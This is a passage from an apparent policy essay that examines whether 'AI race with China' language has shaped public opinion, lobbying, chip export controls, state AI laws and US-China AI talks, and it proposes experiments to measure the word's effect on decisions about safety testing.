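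The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters about federal oversight of AI in eight ways, and support ranged from 59 to 78 percent. The institute takes this as evidence that support holds up when the framing changes. The results are good evidence of broad support, but the questions were about different policies, so the range doesn't measure the effect of wording.

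In the same poll, support for a ban on local data centres was 57 percent when the alternative was data centres with no AI rules, and 38 percent when the alternative included safety rules, although the ban was worded identically. This suggests that race talk could also affect people's choices by leaving them with only two options, winning or losing to China. They may then support a policy that they would reject if offered a third option.

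### Testing the people who decide

The people who decide how long OpenAI tests a model know far more about their rivals than voters do, and they work in teams and have careers at stake. Their knowledge might protect them from being swayed by a misleading label, though the results from the Israeli pilots suggest that the effect isn't limited to students.

Leaders may also respond to race language differently from the public. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, sees a disconnect between how people in power have approached the AI race and how voters feel about it. The poll it reports came from a coalition of creative organisations that campaigns on AI, but the Change Research results support the same conclusion. If race language has persuaded officials but not voters, opinion polls will not show that effect.

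Researchers can study officials directly. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed local policymakers in 2022 and 2023. Local officials don't negotiate with China, but researchers could try the same approach with congressional staff, national regulators and employees of AI companies.

A direct test could adapt Fernández Domingos and Han's AI race game. Researchers would randomly describe the game to players as a race, an arms race, a shared project or simply a decision about developing a technology, keeping the rules and payoffs the same across descriptions. Before each move, players would predict whether their rival would play Safe, and they would be paid for accuracy. Researchers would need to run the test with both prisoner's dilemma and assurance game payoffs, because lower confidence that the rival will play Safe should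 matter more in the assurance game.

| What happens under the race wording | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Players expect less safety from the rival and play Safe less often | The word lowers confidence in rivals |
| Expectations stay the same, but players play Safe less often | The word makes winning seem better or losing seem worse |
| Expectations fall, but players play Safe as often as before | Confidence isn't what decides the choice |
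| Neither changes | The wording has little effect in this game |

Because a game tells players their payoffs, the researchers should also test a more realistic decision. They could show company staff a memo saying that a rival may release a similar model in three weeks, while the company's own safety tests need six. The memo would give everyone the same facts, but only half the staff would read that the company is "in a race" with this rival. All of them would then say how many weeks of testing they would approve, how long they thought the rival would test, and how bad it would be to come second. Hill and Stein used much the same method in their survey of structural biologists, except that they varied whether there was a rival.

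The smaller the effect, the more people an experiment needs to detect it. Suppose half of the participants would run the full tests after reading the neutral memo. Researchers would need roughly 170 people for each wording to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall to 35 percent, which is about the average effect in the label experiments. Detecting a fall to 45 percent would take nearly 1,600 people for each wording, which may be more than the companies would let anyone recruit.

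Even a large experiment would measure only the effect of one more use of the word "race". People who read the neutral memo would still remember years of headlines about an AI race, so the two groups could differ only slightly even if those headlines had already had a large effect on both. Repeating the test with new employees, or in countries where race talk is less common, would help show whether earlier exposure explained the small difference.

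## How race language has been used in lobbying and lawmaking

Experiments can measure how the word "race" affects individual readers when they read it. In politics, people have used the word for almost a decade to ask for particular laws, budgets and contracts, so we can compare what they asked for with what they got.

The fullest history is the Transformer article that draws on "When the chips are down", a paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, who edits Transformer. All four are critics of the race story, and Rendall and colleagues cite their paper as an unpublished manuscript from April 2026. Most of the statements in the article are public and easy to check. But a list of cases where people mentioned China and got what they wanted doesn't show how often people got the same things without mentioning it.

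### From China's plan to American chip controls

One stated purpose of China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI was to build a "first-mover advantage", so American companies did not invent race language. In 2018, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, President Xi ordered China to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies". In China, this language supported state funding and planning.

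Americans soon used similar language for several purposes. Booz Allen Hamilton, a defence contractor, and CSIS, a think tank, compared the AI contest to the space race in a sponsored article in The Atlantic. Mark Zuckerberg used China as an argument against regulation when he testified to the Senate in 2018 about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. He warned that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". In 2019 Mark Esper, then defence secretary, cited China's ambitions when he asked technology companies to work with the military.

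Companies that sold AI to the military made the same case for more spending. Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022. The contract is a good reason to be suspicious of Wang's warning, but the Pentagon might have bought the company's services anyway.

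In 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created to advise on AI and defence, wrote in its report that China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission. According to Transformer, the commissioners wanted more federal money for research, five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. Zuckerberg had also used the rivalry with China, but to argue for a smaller role for the state.

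In September 2022 President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. A few weeks later the government announced its broad chip controls, officially to limit China's military power and human rights abuses. Paul Triolo, a China specialist, describes another motive in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. He writes that in 2021 and 2022 a general worry about the misuse of advanced AI became a worry that China might misuse it or reach AGI first. Transformer also attributes the controls partly to fear of losing a race to AGI. But it dates most of the administration's concern about AGI to after ChatGPT's release, a month after the controls, so military fears were probably more important at first.

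### The same race, opposite policies

The Trump administration kept the race language but changed the policy. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens with the statement that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Officials used this to justify removing regulations, speeding up the construction of data centres and having the government buy more AI. They also promised to export American AI to allies, enforce the chip controls better, and fund safety research on making AI easier to understand and control.

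Supporters of looser and tighter chip controls both say they want America to win. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and AMD, Dario Amodei and Lisa Su, disagreed publicly about the controls two months after the plan came out. The administration was preparing to let Nvidia and AMD sell some chips to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue. Amodei called such sales "mortgaging our future as a country". Su agreed that the most advanced chips should stay under control, but also wanted the world to build its AI on American technology. Nvidia has argued that America "wins" by sharing its technology.

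Critics of export controls can make the same argument about other countries. R Street Institute's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* argues that poorly communicated controls push foreign governments towards local suppliers, and expects China to benefit. The American government acted on both ideas in May 2025 when, according to UTS, it banned Huawei's AI chips worldwide and signed large deals to supply American chips to the Gulf states.

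Chip policy may change again. In November 2026, a scandal involving Nvidia and a customer accused of helping China obtain restricted chips led members of both parties to push for stricter controls, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### SB 1047 and OpenAI's wish list

Race language has mostly been used to argue against safety rules. The best-known example is the campaign against SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required companies to test their most powerful models before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to tell their assembly members that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

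The legislature passed the bill anyway, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In his veto message, he objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones could also be dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a risky setting. He did not mention China, though politicians don't always give their real reasons, and lobbyists may have raised China in private. But Responsible Statecraft reports that the bill's opponents also widely used ordinary economic arguments about innovation, which could have been enough to persuade him.

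A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter bill by the same state senator. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns. The new bill no longer required tests before release, but China was no further behind, since DeepSeek had released its reasoning model in the meantime. The argument about China may have helped to weaken California's rules, but it did not prevent them.

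In its March 2025 submission on the Action Plan, OpenAI cited rivalry with China to support nearly every proposal. Transformer counts more than 30 mentions of China in the document. OpenAI wanted faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI, and relief from state laws. It also wanted freedom to train on copyrighted work, and warned that if only Chinese developers had that freedom, "the race for AI is effectively over".

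The administration included the first two requests in its plan and discouraged burdensome state rules, but left copyright out. If mentioning China were enough to win over the White House, it should have worked for copyright too. A simpler explanation is that the administration already wanted data centres and fewer rules.

### The attempt to override state laws

AI companies would rather answer to one government than to fifty states. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to freeze state AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. The margin overstates the opposition, because supporters such as Senator Ted Cruz also voted for removal once they had lost. Still, the Senate rejected a policy that supporters said was necessary to beat China, even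 though hardly any senators doubted the rivalry.

President Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. In a December 2025 executive order, he wrote that the United States was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the order also withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement that some state laws already conflict with federal rules and are therefore void, though neither the order nor the statement has the force of an act of Congress.

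The proposals in Congress have become weaker:

- The ten-year freeze of 2025 would have covered state AI laws broadly.
- A House draft of June 2026 would have overridden them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
- The FRONTIER Act, which two House members introduced in July, would stop states from adding duties for AI developers in three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports.
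- In November one of the two, Lori Trahan, outlined a new version that would let stricter state laws stand.

Companies would have wanted a single national rule even if China had no AI industry, and some of their arguments for one do not mention China. CCIA, a technology trade group, estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, though that figure depends on CCIA's assumptions about how fast AI will spread. At a debate in December 2026, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, spoke about conflicting definitions and the cost to small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

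The AI industry has spent heavily on elections. In August 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a group that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It has raised more than $100 million and opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta has launched two super PACs of its own.

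In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress, and more than half of voters told an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. Leading the Future backs candidates from both parties, so these results don't show that the super PACs failed.

### What the states did

By CCIA's count, state legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, or about one in nine. Many of these laws have little to do with catastrophic risk, but they show that the industry often loses. In May 2026 CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto SB 5, a broad AI bill, but he signed it. CCIA objected that the bill would fragment regulation, so the case is better evidence about the industry's influence than about race language.

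The federal government has had more success than the trade groups. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill won unanimous support from a House committee but died in the Senate. Its Republican author, Doug Fiefia, then beat a sitting senator in a primary with almost 70 percent of the vote and plans to bring the bill back.

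Colorado replaced its AI law in May 2026 with a weaker one that mainly requires companies to notify people. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over the old law, but no court had ruled when it was replaced. In both states, legislators may have acted because of the administration's power over its own party or in the courts, whether or not they believed in a race.

### The talks with China

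Race language has not stopped the American and Chinese governments from discussing AI. At their summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to cooperate on AI "guardrails", according to the researcher Yaqiu Wang. At a second summit, in Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that a new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November.

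Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, has used the language of both competition and cooperation. Earlier in 2026 he wrote that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any other nation set the global standard. On November 10 he said the United States and China expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two countries' presidents were to take the dialogue further in Shenzhen the following week.

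A week later, the governments had still not said who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Triolo described a more basic problem to VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel*: each government can pass on a warning only if its own companies have to report serious incidents to it, and the two would also have to agree on what counts as serious. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the relationship may not allow much more than these limited results.

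Nothing the two governments have announced would limit how fast either develops AI. Countries that believe they are racing can still agree to warnings and shared testing methods, because these take little away from anyone's lead. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The belief in a race may therefore affect how much the two sides will agree on, even if it doesn't keep them from talking.

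There is one report of the language itself doing harm. Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant had complained that its first line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is the effect critics of race language predict, but it is one person's account of one remark, and the plan's policies might have caused the same trouble even if the opening had been milder.

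### The case for the language

Many people in Washington think "race" is the right word. At a hearing covered in the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*, Republican congressman John Moolenaar said it was essential to keep "a decisive lead in the AI race". Dmitri Alperovitch, who runs a policy institute, told the hearing that AI will transform every industry, battlefield and government. Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, agrees with officials who warn that losing would have military and economic consequences, and adds that the winner will influence the technology's moral character.

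Some defenders also distrust agreements. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that the United States and China compete because they have different ideas of world order, and accuses China of taking the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding the obligations. That is a good reason to verify any agreement that limits AI development, but a weaker reason to reject a channel for warning of accidents, since China gains little by hiding an accident that could spread.

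Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, takes a middle position. He accepts that the competition and the dangers are real, but thinks a strategy built on one decisive finish line could do more damage than the threat it is meant to prevent. The defenders are right that the rivalry is serious, but they need further arguments to justify any particular policy, as the dispute over chips shows.

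### Whether the words changed the outcome

People who use the argument say it works. The investor Marc Andreessen has claimed that policymakers who favour regulation change their position and want to "beat the Chinese" once he brings up China. Hashim told Responsible Statecraft that experienced lobbyists talk about China a lot because it works. But Andreessen is judging his own persuasiveness, and Hashim helped write the paper behind Transformer's history, so he isn't an independent source. Lobbyists may also keep using the argument even if it rarely persuades anyone, since making it takes little effort.

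One participant in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race* said that competition with China does not drive most American policy, and that people overemphasise it because it is simple.

In at least one case, the race argument came after the decision it was used to defend. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on January 20, 2025, the day the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, said that R1 proved Trump right. But Trump had promised before the election to revoke the order. The 2024 Republican platform said the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas, and did not give China as a reason for repealing it.

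The reversal on chips is further evidence that race language alone decides little. It is easier to explain by new officials' different ideas of winning, Nvidia's desire for customers, and the government's 15 percent share of the sales revenue.

The rivalry with China clearly mattered to the original export controls of 2022, because without it there would have been no reason to restrict exports to China in particular. But as with the missile gap, that effect came from what officials believed about a rival, not from the word "race". *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) finds that officials and policy experts largely drive talk of an AI cold war, because they see AI's military uses as vital to national security. If so, companies that talk this way to officials are often repeating what those officials already think.

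Race language therefore seems to have helped mostly when powerful people already wanted the policy. It gave them a patriotic argument and may have won over some who were undecided, but it failed against strong opposition in the Senate and the states. The evidence is too thin to rule out that it decided a close case, possibly SB 1047.

Race language could also affect which ideas politicians are willing to propose, and voting records would not show this. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of the Senate's AI hearings in 2023 and 2024, argues that speakers tied AI so closely to American values that they left little room for criticism. This is plausible for a national limit on the pace of AI, which none of the main federal bills includes, but much less plausible for regulation in general, because state legislators have introduced so many AI bills.
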